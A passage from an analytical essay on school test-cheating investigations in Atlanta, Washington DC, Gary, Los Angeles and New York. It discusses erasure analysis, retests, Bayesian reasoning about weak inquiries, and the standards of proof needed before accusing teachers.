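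In other ways Atlanta's comparison was much weaker than Chicago's. Chicago gave the same children a second test within a month. Atlanta's fifth graders of 2010 were different children from its fifth graders of 2009, and those who had moved up a grade had been through another year of teaching. A school's scores could fall because it had a weaker group of students, a harder test or worse teachers. Most importantly, the state sent monitors where it already suspected cheating. The unflagged schools are a rough control group for publicity, which reached everyone, but not for the effect of monitors on scores at an honest school. The state could have measured this effect, and also caught BEST, by sending monitors to a random selection of unflagged schools as well and comparing the changes.

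The erasure results are therefore better evidence than the scores. Anyone whom the monitors or the publicity deterred in 2010 had probably been changing answers in 2009, but neither result shows who did it. The table also raises doubts about Cascade and Adamsville, where flags disappeared almost as completely as at Venetian Hills although the investigators had found no cheating, perhaps because nobody there was willing to talk.

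### The trial

Hall denied knowingly doing anything wrong. She left the district in 2011, and by February 2012 five educators had lost their licenses. The investigators worried that the district would take the easier course of dismissing the teachers who had confessed and leaving alone those who had kept quiet. If it did, staff would learn to say nothing in the next investigation.

In March 2013 a Fulton County grand jury indicted Hall and 34 other educators under a state racketeering law, which allows prosecutors to treat many separate acts as parts of one criminal enterprise. Most of the others pleaded guilty. Hall died in March 2015 without standing trial. The next month a jury convicted 11 of the 12 remaining defendants of racketeering and acquitted the other. The judge sentenced three area superintendents to seven years in prison, and later that month reduced their sentences to three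 years. Some appeals lasted most of a decade.

The convictions strongly support the claim that staff conspired, at least among the people the jury considered. Most of the 178 never faced a jury, and Hall's denial was never tested in court.

### What happened to the students

The investigators said that cheating had harmed thousands of children, mainly because false scores kept them from getting extra help. At Kennedy Middle School, children who could not read got the highest possible result on the state reading test. A principal at another middle school noticed that students were arriving several grade levels behind what their elementary school scores indicated. An area superintendent berated him for raising the problem.

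These cases show how the harm could occur but not how large it was on average. Tim Sass, an economist at Georgia State University, tried to measure the average harm under a contract with the district. According to Atlanta Public Schools' *CRCT Erasure Analysis and Ongoing Remediation Update*, he controlled for students' background, disabilities, school and 2009–10 test scores. The 2010 scores are a sensible starting point because that test was more closely watched. Two children who scored the same in 2010 probably knew about the same amount, even if one had a false score from 2009. If the child with the false score did worse in later years, missing out on help is a plausible reason.

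The study found that the affected students later scored lower in reading and English, with mixed results in mathematics. Using 2010 scores as the baseline may understate the damage, because those scores already reflect anything a child had failed to learn by that spring. The study may also overstate the damage, because it did not account for teachers' experience or effectiveness. If the schools that cheated also had weaker teachers in the following years, some of the later shortfall would have happened without any tampering.

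## Washington, DC, and other places where flags were not resolved

In Washington, a testing company counted erasures and flagged about half of the public schools, but nobody has established how many of them cheated. The same company counted erasures in much the same way in Atlanta, where the flags led to confessions because a governor appointed investigators who could subpoena records and who offered to help teachers who talked.

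An inquiry resolves a flag by finding either evidence of tampering or an innocent explanation that fits the answer sheets. An inquiry that finds nothing may have done neither, and how reassuring it is depends on how likely it was to detect cheating that had really happened. Let p be the probability, before the inquiry, that a flagged class cheated, and let d be the chance that the inquiry would expose a class that did. If it finds nothing, the probability becomes

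p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that a flagged classroom's teacher cheated. If an inquiry would expose 80 percent of cheaters, finding nothing lowers that probability to 32 percent. If it would expose only 10 percent, the probability is still 68 percent. Interviews alone can miss most cheaters. KPMG's staff heard no confessions in Atlanta, but less than a year later the governor's investigators had 82.

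### Flags and bonuses in 2008

Washington's students took the DC Comprehensive Assessment System (DC CAS) each April. Michelle Rhee, who ran the city's schools from 2007 to 2010, replaced many principals and paid bonuses at schools with large gains. Gillum and Bello, who investigated the scores for USA Today in 2011, reported that she gave out more than $1.5 million for the 2007 and 2008 results. Teachers at the winning schools could get $8,000 each and principals $10,000. According to an interview released with Anderson's *Closing Memorandum for File 11-000491* (2013), which ended a federal inquiry, the award at Hearst Elementary was about $168,000 and depended on the scores of about 18 students, which works out to more than $9,000 per student.

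In fall 2008 the state superintendent's office, Washington's equivalent of a state education department, noticed large gains on that spring's test and asked the testing company, CTB/McGraw-Hill, to analyze erasures. The company flagged 96 schools, including eight of the ten whose staff had received bonuses. If half of all schools were flagged, at least eight of ten schools picked at random would be flagged about 5 percent of the time, so the overlap is suggestive but not strong evidence of cheating. Children who correct more of their mistakes also score higher, so there would probably be some overlap even without cheating.

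The company usually flagged a class if its average number of wrong-to-right erasures was at least four standard deviations above the city's average. On a normal curve, an honest class has about a 1 in 30,000 chance of being flagged. The city had roughly 1,200 tested classrooms a few years later, so with two subjects each, chance should have produced practically no flags. If classmates' erasure counts had a correlation of 0.10, as in the Georgia example, there would be about 20 flags, and the lopsided spread of erasure counts would add some more. A consultant to the district counted 191 flagged teachers at 70 schools. The superintendent's office had sent two lists, made by different methods, which probably explains why his number of schools differs from USA Today's. If the lists followed the company's usual rule, luck and ordinary resemblance among classmates can't explain most of these flags,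 though cheating or unusual but honest test-taking habits could.

In November 2008 the state superintendent, Deborah Gist, asked the district to investigate and report within 60 days. Seven charter schools that received the same request carried out inquiries. The district questioned the statistics and asked for more time, and an official in the superintendent's office later told federal investigators that the district appeared to be "stalling".

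The district did have reasons to question the statistics. The two lists disagreed, and HuffPost reports that the testing company warned that the statistic calculated for each school matched no known way of analyzing erasures. But the company also said the data could properly be used to pick cases for follow-up. The consultant had urged the district to get the raw data and run its own analysis, which was a sensible way to settle a dispute about method. Instead, the district's data chief wrote that the district had to be confident in the data before causing the "disruption and alarm" of an investigation. Gist left in April 2009, and her successor dropped the request. The city's general counsel later said the inquiry had probably ended because it came too close to the 2009 tests. Nobody investigated any district school over the 2008 results.

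By the time the company looked for erasures, a retest like Chicago's was impossible because the students, who had taken the test in April, were in new classrooms with new teachers. The scanner had recorded the erasures when it scored the sheets, so the superintendent's office could have asked for the analysis in May.

### Eight schools and no question about cheating

The company flagged 46 district schools after the 2009 test, and the superintendent's office chose eight of them for investigation. The district hired Caveon, the test security company that later worked for Atlanta's commission, for about $100,000. Caveon's president, John Fremer, told Gillum and Bello that the work was limited and focused on procedures, such as who had received training and how schools stored the booklets. "We didn't ask if teachers cheated," he said. The district also did not ask Caveon to analyze the answers.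 A district official sat in on every teacher interview, and sometimes the principal did too.

Caveon cleared all but one of the eight schools. At Burrville Elementary, a teacher had wrongly cleaned up stray marks on answer sheets, and the state superintendent's office invalidated the class's scores. At Stanton Elementary, one fourth-grade class had about ten times the average number of wrong-to-right erasures. Caveon found no violation there, but the district barred a teacher from giving future tests.

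J.O. Wilson Elementary was not among the eight, although the testing company had flagged about 80 percent of its classrooms in 2009. Its staff received bonuses the next year. A senior district official later told investigators that J.O. Wilson was "a great school" where a visitor would be thrilled by the teaching. She may have been right, but good teaching doesn't explain the erasures.

DC Public Schools' *DCPS Underscores Its Commitment to Testing Integrity* offered two innocent explanations for the erasures. The test had no time limit, so students could go back over their answers. One teacher had also told students to mark wrong options with an "X" in the test booklet, and some might have marked the answer sheet by mistake. Investigators could have checked the second explanation on the answer sheets, because a student who crosses out wrong options will often leave erased marks in two or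 three bubbles on the same line, while a student correcting an answer usually leaves only one. Investigators who never looked at the sheets could not tell the two patterns apart.

### Noyes

USA Today's report of March 2011 concentrated on the Crosby S. Noyes Education Campus, which the district had featured in recruitment advertisements. Only 10 percent of its students were proficient in mathematics in 2006, but 58 percent were in 2008. In reading, the school went through a full rise and fall:

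| Year | Noyes students proficient in reading |
|---|---|
| 2006 | 24% |
| 2007 | 44% |
| 2008 | 62% |
| 2009 | 84% |
| 2010 | 61% |

The 23-point drop in 2010 compares with an average drop of 4 points at the city's elementary schools. The testing company flagged six of the eight Noyes classrooms tested in 2008, and 80 percent of classrooms in each of the next two years. In one seventh-grade class, students averaged 12.7 wrong-to-right erasures on the 2009 reading test, compared with a city average below one. A single child who had marked answers on the wrong lines could not account for the class's average, because in a class of 20 that child would need about 230 wrong-to-right erasures.

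Two days after publication, investigators could still have seized the 2010 answer sheets, but the school's 2010 classes had long since moved on. The acting chancellor, Kaya Henderson, formerly Rhee's deputy, asked the city's inspector general to investigate, and he reported 17 months later, in August 2012. *Testimony of Charles J. Willoughby, Inspector General* (2013) describes the lax security his office found at Noyes over three school years. At least three people had keys to the office where the school kept the tests. Students also got the same answer sheet back on each day of testing, so anyone with a key could have altered earlier answers overnight.

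Some erasures may be innocent, because the same practice also let children go back and change the previous day's answers. If other schools used it too, it wouldn't explain why Noyes had so many more erasures than they did.

The inspector general found that one teacher had apparently helped students identify wrong answers, but found nothing to corroborate the claim that staff had altered answer sheets. According to the Washington Examiner's *Inspector general confirms cheating at D.C. elementary school*, monitors said that the former principal, Wayne Ryan, had kept them out of classrooms during the tests. Ryan denied this.

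Willoughby gave several reasons for not examining other schools. Caveon had found no leads, the staff he interviewed who had worked elsewhere did not mention cheating there, and he thought improper practices would diminish once people knew about the investigation. That may be true of future tests, but the flags were about past ones. His reliance on Caveon is the weakest part of the argument, because Caveon was unlikely to find leads by asking teachers about training and storage in front of a district official.

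### The federal inquiry

Ryan's successor at Noyes, Adell Cothorne, sued the district in May 2011 under a law that lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf over false claims for federal money. *Education Department Finds No Evidence Of Widespread Cheating On D.C. Exams* (Breslow, 2013) recounts her story of finding three school employees in an office with erasers and completed practice tests. The district says it has no record that she reported this, but her lawyers say she has documents proving she did.

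The federal Department of Education's inspector general joined the city's inquiry and also investigated the lawsuit. The court had sealed the suit, so the federal agents could not tell the city's investigators about Cothorne's allegations until May 2012, by which time the city had finished its work. More than half of the 48 people interviewed had a connection to Noyes, and only a few came from other schools.

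One Noyes teacher's account suggests a check that nobody seems to have pursued. Her students marked their answers to a practice test in both their booklets and their answer sheets, and she kept the booklets. When some scores came back higher than she expected, she compared the two for two or three students and found more right answers on the answer sheets. Another teacher told her that he had seen the same in his class. Children can miscopy answers, but that should lower scores more often than raise them. If the students also wrote in their booklets on the real test, the booklets could have provided an untouched second record of their answers without a retest.

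However, the federal inquiry was about funding. Its lawyers concluded that Washington would probably have received the money whatever its scores, and that nobody had knowingly lied to get it. The Justice Department declined to join the lawsuit. Anderson reports that the investigation did not confirm widespread cheating, and that by then nobody could determine the true scores.

### What the inquiries left out

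In April 2013 Henderson told a city council hearing that six investigations had all found no evidence of widespread cheating, as Sanchez (2013), in *Long-Lost Memo Stirs Allegation Of Cheating In D.C. Schools*, reported. None of them retested students, and the interview notes released with the federal memorandum mention no oath. They differed in other ways:

| Inquiry | Tests and schools covered | Answer sheets and data | Interviews | Independence |
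|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caveon | 2009, eight schools | No analysis | A district official present; no question about cheating | Hired by the district |
| City inspector general | 2009 to 2011, Noyes only | No analysis reported | Staff, monitors and parents | Outside the district, but relied partly on Caveon |
| Federal inspector general | Mostly Noyes | Analyzed funding, not erasures | 48 people, some by the city's investigators | Outside the city |
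| Alvarez and Marsal, auditors | 2011 and 2012, classrooms flagged citywide | Flags from erasures, gains and spread of scores | Students as well as staff | Hired by the state superintendent's office |

Caveon also reviewed the 2010 results. The auditors' work was the broadest. For the 2011 test, they confirmed cheating in two of 60 classrooms, according to DC Public Schools' *Independent Test Security Investigators Release 2011 DC CAS Report* (2012). For 2012, they found critical violations in 18 of 41 groups of students. The higher rate may reflect better-chosen flags or a stricter definition, rather than more cheating. Student interviews also helped. One child told the auditors that a teacher would point to a wrong answer and say to pick another. But both tests came after the newspaper's report and after the district had put an observer in every school, so these audits are weak evidence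 about 2008.

The Los Angeles Times' *Education advocate Michelle Rhee fends off accusations* pointed out in 2013 that no inquiry had analyzed the 2008 answer sheets in depth. The company had flagged more schools in 2008 than in either of the next two years. The six investigations mostly concerned other years or a single school.

That spring the television journalist John Merrow published the memo that Fay "Sandy" Sanford, the consultant who had counted the 191 teachers, had written in January 2009 and marked confidential. Maxwell (2013), in *Secret Memo Suggests Cheating Likely Widespread in D.C. Under Rhee*, reports that Sanford urged the district's leaders to take seriously the possibility that these teachers had changed answers. He singled out Aiton Elementary, whose staff had received bonuses. Rhee said she did not recall the memo, and Henderson said she first learned of it in 2013.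 Merrow said a reliable source had been in meetings where both women discussed it.

The memo added less evidence than the headlines suggested. Sanford had worked from the analysis in Gist's November letter, which the district's leaders already had, and he wrote that he needed more information before he could make confident recommendations. The memo matters mainly because it shows that the district's own adviser thought the flags deserved a serious look.

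### The district's case and the critics' reply

The district has a reasonable case. Erasures do not prove cheating, as the testing company said, and no inquiry found an adult who admitted changing answer sheets. The senior official who praised J.O. Wilson also contrasted Washington with Atlanta, where many people had phoned in complaints. She said somebody would have reported cheating in Washington, which she called a small town with a culture of "tattle-tales". If the district had accused 191 teachers on the basis of a disputed statistic, it would probably have accused some honest ones.

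Critics reply that the district never looked properly. Merrow said that the data from 2008 still existed and could be used if anyone had the will. Parents had questioned Noyes's scores as early as 2003. A former teacher who had doubted her students' results asked Gillum and Bello, "Who do you tell?" In Atlanta, teachers who reported cheating risked punishment.

The critics are right that the inquiries were too weak to clear the flagged schools, but that doesn't show that those schools cheated. If the probability that a school cheated was 70 percent before a weak inquiry, it stays near 70 percent after the inquiry finds nothing. That is well short of what is needed to conclude that any particular school cheated.

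### Scores after the district tightened security

In 2011 the district sent observers to every school and added a seal to test booklets that only students could break. Of the 41 schools with classrooms flagged in 2010, 24 had lower pass rates in both reading and mathematics, and another ten had lower pass rates in one of the two, according to a newspaper item reposted in Big Education Ape's *Did D.C. test scores fall as security tightened?* (2011). Noyes and J.O. Wilson had some of the largest drops.

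These numbers are less striking than they look. If each pass rate had an even chance of falling, about 10 of the 41 schools would fall in both reading and mathematics if the two were independent, and about 20, give or take about three, if they always moved together. The truth is probably somewhere between, so 24 schools falling in both is more than one would expect, but a bad year across the whole city could account for it.

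A comparison with the 80 or so unflagged schools is missing. It would have been fairer than Atlanta's because every school in Washington had an observer, though schools with earlier problems got extra monitoring. If scores had fallen by 8 points at the flagged schools and by 1 at the others, there would be a 7-point difference to explain. Some of that difference could come from regression to the mean, new principals or, as in Atlanta, comparing different children.

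Results from single schools are even harder to interpret. Before a change of staff at Hearst, about 92 percent of a third-grade class of 26 were proficient in mathematics. Afterward the figure was no higher than 70 percent. But these were different children, and two classes of that size typically differ by about 11 points by chance, so the drop is only about twice the typical difference. Cothorne says that scores at Noyes fell by 25 percent after she tightened security. Earlier cheating could explain that drop, but so could disruption to teaching from a new principal and a public scandal.

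### Gary, Indiana

Officials in Washington at least argued over the flags. Indiana's education department flagged 90 schools for excessive erasures in 2010, but it did not tell the public, and it told districts that it would "not investigate this issue further nor institute any consequences". The Atlanta Journal-Constitution obtained the department's letter to Gary, where the state had flagged eight of the 12 elementary and middle schools, more than in any other district.

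The state told Gary to look into the flags, and the district asked the principals, who had access to the tests and whose schools benefited from the scores. At Beveridge Elementary, answer sheets from one third-grade class showed 122 changed answers on each of two tests, and 95 and 96 of the changes, or about 78 percent, were from wrong to right. Georgia's statewide share was 62 percent on the one test given earlier, and with 122 erasures, chance typically moves the share by about 4 points. The principal reported that the teacher had erased stray marks and darkened faint answers. Such cleaning can produce false wrong-to-right erasures, but somebody would have had to look at the sheets to know whether it had.

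The principal also heard a secondhand claim that two staff members had been erasing answers in the library. She asked three times who the witness was, but the teacher who had relayed the claim refused to say. The matter seems to have ended there, although the pass rate in third-grade language arts had risen by 44 percentage points in a year.

Another principal proposed that students practice with pencils that had no erasers. This would reduce flags caused by children who change their minds, but it would not stop adults from changing answers. In draft talking points for the superintendent, the district warned that the state might launch a "real" investigation if the erasures continued.

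### Los Angeles, 1985 to 1988

Los Angeles got further than Washington or Gary because it examined the answer sheets. The California Assessment Program tested third and sixth graders to measure schools and gave no scores for individual children. In 1986 the state began using a scanner to detect erasures and notified districts about schools with erasure rates far above the average of about 3 percent of answers. The Los Angeles Times' *Pressure for High Scores Blamed in Test Cheating* (1988) reports that Linda Pursell, who ran the district's testing unit, spent Christmas Eve of that year going through the booklets by hand. Most of the changes were from wrong to right. Some bubbles had spiral strokes and others straight ones, which suggested that two people had filled them in.

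The district eventually identified 25 classes at 18 schools. In one class, 106 of 107 changed answers went from wrong to right. The superintendent told the school board that "someone other than the students" had changed answers. A retest would have added little by then, because the tampering was no longer in doubt and the district needed to know who had held the booklets.

Officials could not find out who had altered the tests. Students in a class took different versions, so nobody could correct them all from one key. Officials estimated that altering a test took about ten minutes, or five hours for a class of 30. That should have narrowed the search to people who had the booklets for a long time, but some schools had them for 17 days. The Los Angeles Times' *Education Board Informed of Lax Test Procedures* reports that 13 of the 18 schools had kept the booklets in unlocked places, and that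 teachers, aides and coordinators had all "cleaned up" the answer sheets.

The district made matters worse by claiming more than it could prove. Its associate superintendent, Paul Possemato, said at first that 25 teachers and an aide had changed answers or coached students, and the Los Angeles Times' *40 Grade Schools Cheated on Skill Tests, State Finds* (1988) reported that staff had admitted it. The next week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Schools Can’t Pin Down Blame for Cheating on Test*, he said the district could not prove "who had the eraser in their hand". He also said officials could not, for legal reasons, ask teachers directly whether they had tampered with the tests.

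San Bernardino's school district had a similar case and questioned its suspect, who resigned. A resignation is not a confession, but it suggests that the evidence in Los Angeles might have led to more if anyone had questioned the suspects there. Instead, Possemato's claims angered thousands of Los Angeles teachers, who protested and refused to give standardized tests until the district apologized and improved security. *Los Angeles Puts Standardized Testing on Hold, After Furor Over Cheating Incidents* (Rothman, 1988) reports that the district postponed that autumn's tests and hired a law firm to investigate.

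In 1990 the Los Angeles school district sent disciplinary letters to several teachers, administrators and aides at the suspect schools. According to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. Schools Issue Reprimands Over Cheating on Tests* (1990), the letters said that the district had "no direct evidence of your involvement" and that the recipients had denied any wrongdoing, but reprimanded them for contributing to a breakdown in test security. The district reprimanded them all, though some may have changed answers and others may only have left a cupboard unlocked.

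## Standards of proof and the risk of false accusation

Los Angeles knew that adults had altered answer sheets but not which adults, and it reprimanded people it could not connect to the tampering. A district with only a statistical flag is in a weaker position, because it doesn't yet know whether anyone cheated.

### Thirty-nine flagged classrooms

In the earlier example of 1,000 classes, 40 of which cheated, a method that caught half the cheaters and flagged 2 percent of the honest classes marked 20 cheating classes and about 19 honest ones. If the district accused all 39 teachers, about 49 percent of the accusations would be false. The 2 percent error rate is the chance that an honest class gets flagged, so it doesn't mean that a flagged teacher is 98 percent likely to be guilty.

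This calculation is cautious because the 2 percent rate is for unusually successful teachers. With Jacob and Levitt's estimate of 1 in 1,000 for honest classes in general, the flags would include one honest class instead of 19. But 2 percent is the fairer figure for teachers who really are that good, and they are the ones a district would most regret accusing.

The answer also depends on the base rate. In 2001 The Chicago Reporter published an early estimate by the same two economists of about 2 percent, or some 700 cases between 1993 and 1999. At that rate, two flags in three would be wrong. A district has to estimate its own base rate from the same kind of flags it is trying to interpret.

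### What a second piece of evidence adds

The arithmetic is easier with odds, meaning the number of cheating classes for each honest one. Before anybody looks at the scores, the odds are 40 to 960, or 1 to 24. A piece of evidence multiplies them by its likelihood ratio:

chance of the evidence if the class cheated / chance of the evidence if it did not.

The flag's likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.02, or 25, which raises the odds that a flagged class cheated to 25 to 24. If the district retests the 39 flagged classes, and scores drop sharply in 90 percent of cheating classes and 5 percent of honest ones, a sharp drop has a likelihood ratio of 18. That raises the odds to almost 19 to 1, a probability of 95 percent. About 18 of the 20 flagged classes that cheated, and one of the 19 that did not, would remain under suspicion.

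The same retest also helps clear innocent teachers. If a class keeps its gains, the likelihood ratio is 0.10/0.95, or about one ninth, and the probability that its teacher cheated falls from 51 percent to 10 percent.

Multiplying the ratios is legitimate only if the two pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that an honest class that was flagged is no more likely than any other honest class to fail the retest. Suppose the district skipped the retest and ran another answer-pattern statistic on the same answer sheets. It might again pick out 90 percent of the cheating classes. But the 19 honest classes were flagged because their answers were odd, so perhaps 40 percent of them would fail this check too. The ratio would then be only 2.25, and the probability of cheating would rise to 70 percent, not the 95 percent the district would calculate if it assumed independence.

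A retest comes closer to independent evidence because the questions, answer sheets and supervisor are all new. It isn't fully independent, since a class that was lucky in May is more likely both to be flagged and to score lower on the retest, but matched control classes measure that effect. A colleague's tip can also be strong evidence if it came before anyone had analyzed the scores. If the colleague already knew the class was under suspicion, the tip adds much less.

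### From a classroom to a person

Even a 95 percent probability of cheating applies to a classroom rather than to a particular adult. Before a district accuses anyone, it has to know whether the scores were inflated, whether an adult changed or supplied the answers, and which adult did it.

| Question | Evidence that helps | An innocent possibility that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Was the score inflated? | A supervised retest with control classes | The students gave up on a test that did not count |
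| Did an adult change or supply the answers? | Erasures, pencil strokes, students' accounts | The students copied, or had seen the questions by accident |
| Which adult did it? | Keys, storage records, witnesses, confessions | Somebody else had the answer sheets |

Scores can be inflated when no one has cheated. At Calabasas High School in California, the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which gives the SAT college admission test, concluded that about 20 students might "inadvertently" have seen test questions in a private tutor's study materials. ETS told them to retake the test or lose their scores, and most chose to retake it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Students With Disputed SAT Scores Will Retake Exam*. ETS only had to decide whether to trust the scores, not whether anyone had behaved badly.

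Uncertainty compounds with each question investigators have to answer. Suppose they are 95 percent sure that a class's scores were inflated, 90 percent sure that an adult was responsible if they were, and 60 percent sure that any adult responsible was the class's own teacher, rather than the colleague who gave the test or the coordinator who stored it. The probability that the teacher did it is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60, or 51 percent, and even after a retest the case against her is no stronger than the case against her classroom was at the beginning.

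Most Chicago teachers swapped classes for the test, and one teacher told The Chicago Reporter that she believed some of her colleagues had made a deal: "I'll cheat for you if you cheat for me." If so, a teacher could be guilty of cheating for a class without having touched its answer sheets.

### How much proof for which penalty

How sure a district should be depends on what it is about to do. If punishing an honest person is k times as bad as letting a cheater go unpunished, punishment does more good than harm only when the probability of guilt is above

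k / (k + 1).

If accusing an innocent teacher is as bad as missing a cheater, the threshold for an accusation is a 50 percent chance of cheating. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer, which makes a false accusation ten times as bad and raises the threshold to 91 percent. A retest takes up an honest class's morning and causes some annoyance. If that is a twentieth as bad as missing a cheater, a 5 percent chance of cheating is enough to justify a retest, and the flag alone puts the chance well above that.

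American law has similar graded standards of proof, although courts don't attach percentages to them. To cancel a score, a testing company may need only a reasonable doubt about whether it is valid. New York's education law, as given in the New York State Senate's *Due process* (2014), requires more: a testing agency needs "substantial evidence" from an investigation before it cancels a score for a suspected irregularity. Courts usually define that as evidence a reasonable person could accept as adequate, which can be less than proof that cheating was more likely than not. To dismiss a teacher, a district generally has to show at a hearing that the misconduct was more likely than not. A criminal conviction, like those of the 11 Atlanta educators, requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

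If "more likely than not" meant any probability above 50 percent, a district could dismiss all 39 flagged teachers even though 19 of them were honest. In practice, tribunals want evidence about the particular person. Chicago's board attorney thought that proving cheating usually required an eyewitness, and even after the 2002 retest the district sought to dismiss only seven people.

Measurement specialists, including Sinharay, Qualls and CTB, also advise against punishing anyone without evidence beyond the statistics, partly because honest classes don't behave exactly as the models assume. Even a perfect statistic would not show who had the answer sheets, and that problem kept Georgia's licensing body from acting on Atlanta's referrals.

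Canceling scores is a milder step, but the burden falls on the students. When ETS caught seven of 79 students cheating on an Advanced Placement biology exam at Crescenta Valley High School in California, it threw out all 79 scores. According to the Los Angeles Times' *50 Students, Parents Boycott Retest for Invalidated Exam*, more than 50 people protested outside the retest. Most of the 79 had presumably done nothing wrong, but they had to study for the exam again or go without a score.

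### New York's 1999 accusations

In December 1999, New York City's special commissioner of investigation, who was independent of the school system, accused 52 educators at 32 schools of helping students cheat. *Cheating the Children* (Loughran and Comiskey, 1999) describes the inquiry, which began in July 1998 when teachers at two Bronx schools explained on camera how they and others had manipulated scores. Investigators then interviewed students at those schools and others.

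The schemes at the two Bronx schools would have been hard to detect with the statistics described so far. Children wrote their answers on loose-leaf paper, a teacher checked them against a palm-sized answer key, and the children copied the corrected answers onto the official sheet. The staff chose this method because it left few erasures. Some keys had dots beside the hardest questions to mark the ones teachers should not help with, because a run of correct answers there would look suspicious. Leaving those questions alone would also weaken Jacob and Levitt's best predictor, the tendency to get hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

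The investigators therefore relied on what people told them, with some support from test scores. One girl's reading score rose from the 12th percentile to the 81st with an adult's help and fell to the 19th the next year. A teacher who had taken part in the cheating handed over the loose-leaf sheets her class had used in 1995. A teacher at a Brooklyn school admitted having her students write on scrap paper first to avoid erasures. She denied marking their mistakes, but eight students said she had.

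*N.Y.C. Probe Levels Test-Cheating Charges* (Hoff, 1999) reported that more than 50 educators faced dismissal, and quoted the chancellor, Rudolph Crew, who promised to make an example of the guilty: "I will fire them as quickly as I possibly can." But the commissioner's office had recommended dismissal for 12 and lesser discipline for the other 40.

The teachers' union hired Thomas Thacher, a former assistant district attorney, to review the investigation. In his report, he called it "flawed, unreliable, and unfair" (Reid, 2001, *N.Y.C. Union Report Blasts Cheating Probe*). Thacher said that the investigators had ignored evidence in the teachers' favor and had never interviewed many of the accused. Loughran and Comiskey say that everyone they named had a chance to talk and that many declined. Thacher accepted that there was evidence of cheating in some cases, but he said that some teachers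 had used old tests for practice without realizing that the questions would come up again, and that students who described teachers telling them to change answers were talking about practice tests.

Practice on old tests could reasonably explain some of the accusations. It could inflate a class's scores without anybody intending to cheat, and a nine-year-old might well confuse a practice test with the real one. It doesn't explain the palm-sized answer keys or the accounts of teachers who confessed to using them. The commissioner, Edward Stancik, replied that the union had hired a firm to find fault with his report. He conceded that his office had interviewed one child without a parent's consent.

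The annual report of the Special Commissioner of Investigation, which covers September 1999 to June 2002, gives some of the outcomes. It also describes two follow-up inquiries. Across all three, it reports what happened to ten educators whom the office had wanted dismissed:

| Outcome | Educators |
|---|---|
| Dismissed | 2 |
| Resigned or retired | 4 |
| Suspended for six months without pay | 1 |
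| Reprimanded under a settlement | 1 |
| Found not guilty, or no cause for discipline | 2 |

One of the two people cleared at hearings was the principal of PS 234, whose case opens *Cheating the Children*. The share of the school's students reading at grade level had risen from 29 to 51 percent, and children had told investigators that the principal corrected their answers on scrap paper. In January 2002 a hearing found her not guilty. The annual report doesn't explain why, so an outsider can't tell whether the children's accounts proved unreliable or the city had too little evidence to support them.

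One teacher was accused of looking at a test three days early and using it to prepare her students. The commissioner's office accused a colleague of the same thing but recommended only discipline, and the colleague received a letter of reprimand. A hearing found no cause to discipline the first teacher. Two people accused of the same conduct can therefore end up with different records, depending partly on whether the case goes to a hearing.

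The report describes a hearing decision for only three of the ten, and the educator won two of those. That isn't a reliable estimate of how many of the accused were innocent, because people who face strong evidence have good reason to resign first, which leaves the doubtful cases for the hearings. A settlement doesn't prove guilt either, since an honest teacher may prefer a reprimand to the risk of losing her job.

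The vast majority of the 40 other educators also received reprimands. FairTest's *Questionable Cheating Allegations* says that the city "quietly dropped" the charges against dozens of teachers. The annual report contradicts this, although a letter in a file is far less than Crew had promised. Reid reports that, by the union's count, 17 educators had resigned, retired or lost their jobs by early 2001. Reid also reports that at least two educators the district had fired got their jobs back after hearings.

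### Accused and later cleared

Official findings of cheating can also be wrong. Investigators in New York's education department concluded that a department head at Brooklyn's Cobble Hill high school had tampered with the state's Regents exams and that her principal had covered it up. She resigned in 2004, and the city put her on its do-not-rehire list. The office of the Special Commissioner of Investigation, by then under Richard Condon, later reexamined the case, according to a letter from the commissioner to the schools chancellor, and Condon cleared her. *Ex-H.S. dept. chair cleared*, in the LI Herald, reports that he found the education department's chief investigator had let the teacher who accused her direct the inquiry.

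An inquiry run by the accuser adds almost no evidence for the accusation. It would probably have reached the same conclusion whether or not the department head had cheated, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. The department, however, treated the inquiry's finding as independent confirmation.

An investigation can harm innocent people. In Wyandanch, on Long Island, a school district made three administrators work from home for ten months over claims that they had inflated Regents scores. Newsday reports that a new superintendent reinstated them after an investigation found no evidence of tampering.

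Chicago's retests cleared people faster, but the district made little use of the results. The teacher whose class it retested three years in a row passed each time. At the invented rates above, a teacher who cheated every year would pass three retests about once in 1,000 tries, while an honest one would pass all three 86 percent of the time. That is very strong evidence that she was not cheating every year. It is weaker evidence about any single year, since a cheating class has a one in ten chance of passing one retest. The district could have lowered a teacher's chance of selection after each clean retest, while leaving her unsure whether she would be retested, instead of selecting her on gains alone every spring.

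### When the accused can take the test again

Students whom a testing company suspects of cheating often get a choice that accused teachers don't. In May 1982, 18 of Jaime Escalante's students at Garfield High School in East Los Angeles took the Advanced Placement calculus exam, which lets high school students earn college credit. The Los Angeles Times' *The Escalante Equation* (1988) recounts that a reader at ETS, the testing company, noticed the same strange errors in two students' solutions to Question Six, and that other readers found more. ETS decided that 12 exams had suspicious answers to that question and that 14, including those 12, each matched another exam's multiple-choice answers to a degree expected in only one case in 100,000.

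ETS challenged all 14 scores. The students could let ETS cancel their scores and refund the fee, send in evidence, go to arbitration or their college, or retake the exam. They denied copying, and one explained that their steps looked alike because their teacher accepted only his own method. Twelve retook the exam under heavy supervision after a weekend of preparation, and all passed.

The retest settled whether the students knew calculus, but not whether some had copied, because a student who could pass without Question Six would pass the second exam either way. Years later, ten of the students let the journalist Jay Mathews see their original papers. Nine had made the same error on Question Six, one that ETS's review board said did not follow from the steps before it. A shared method explains matching steps better than it explains a matching error of that kind. Two students told Mathews,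 on condition of anonymity, that a classmate had passed around a suggested solution near the end of the exam. One later wrote to him that this had been a joke. Others continued to deny any copying.

The tenth paper belonged to Leticia Rodriguez, who had approached Question Six differently and got it right. ETS had challenged her score because her multiple-choice answers agreed too closely with someone else's. She earned a 5, the top grade, on both exams, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lessons for a lifetime*. Answer-similarity statistics usually can't tell a copier from the person copied, so ETS could have flagged her because someone copied from her. But the two students who admitted copying said nobody had copied on the multiple-choice section. If that was true, the agreement, which ETS expected in one case in 100,000, had another cause, perhaps a year of intensive lessons from the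 same teacher. The delay in confirming Rodriguez's score contributed to a bad start at Princeton, and she transferred.

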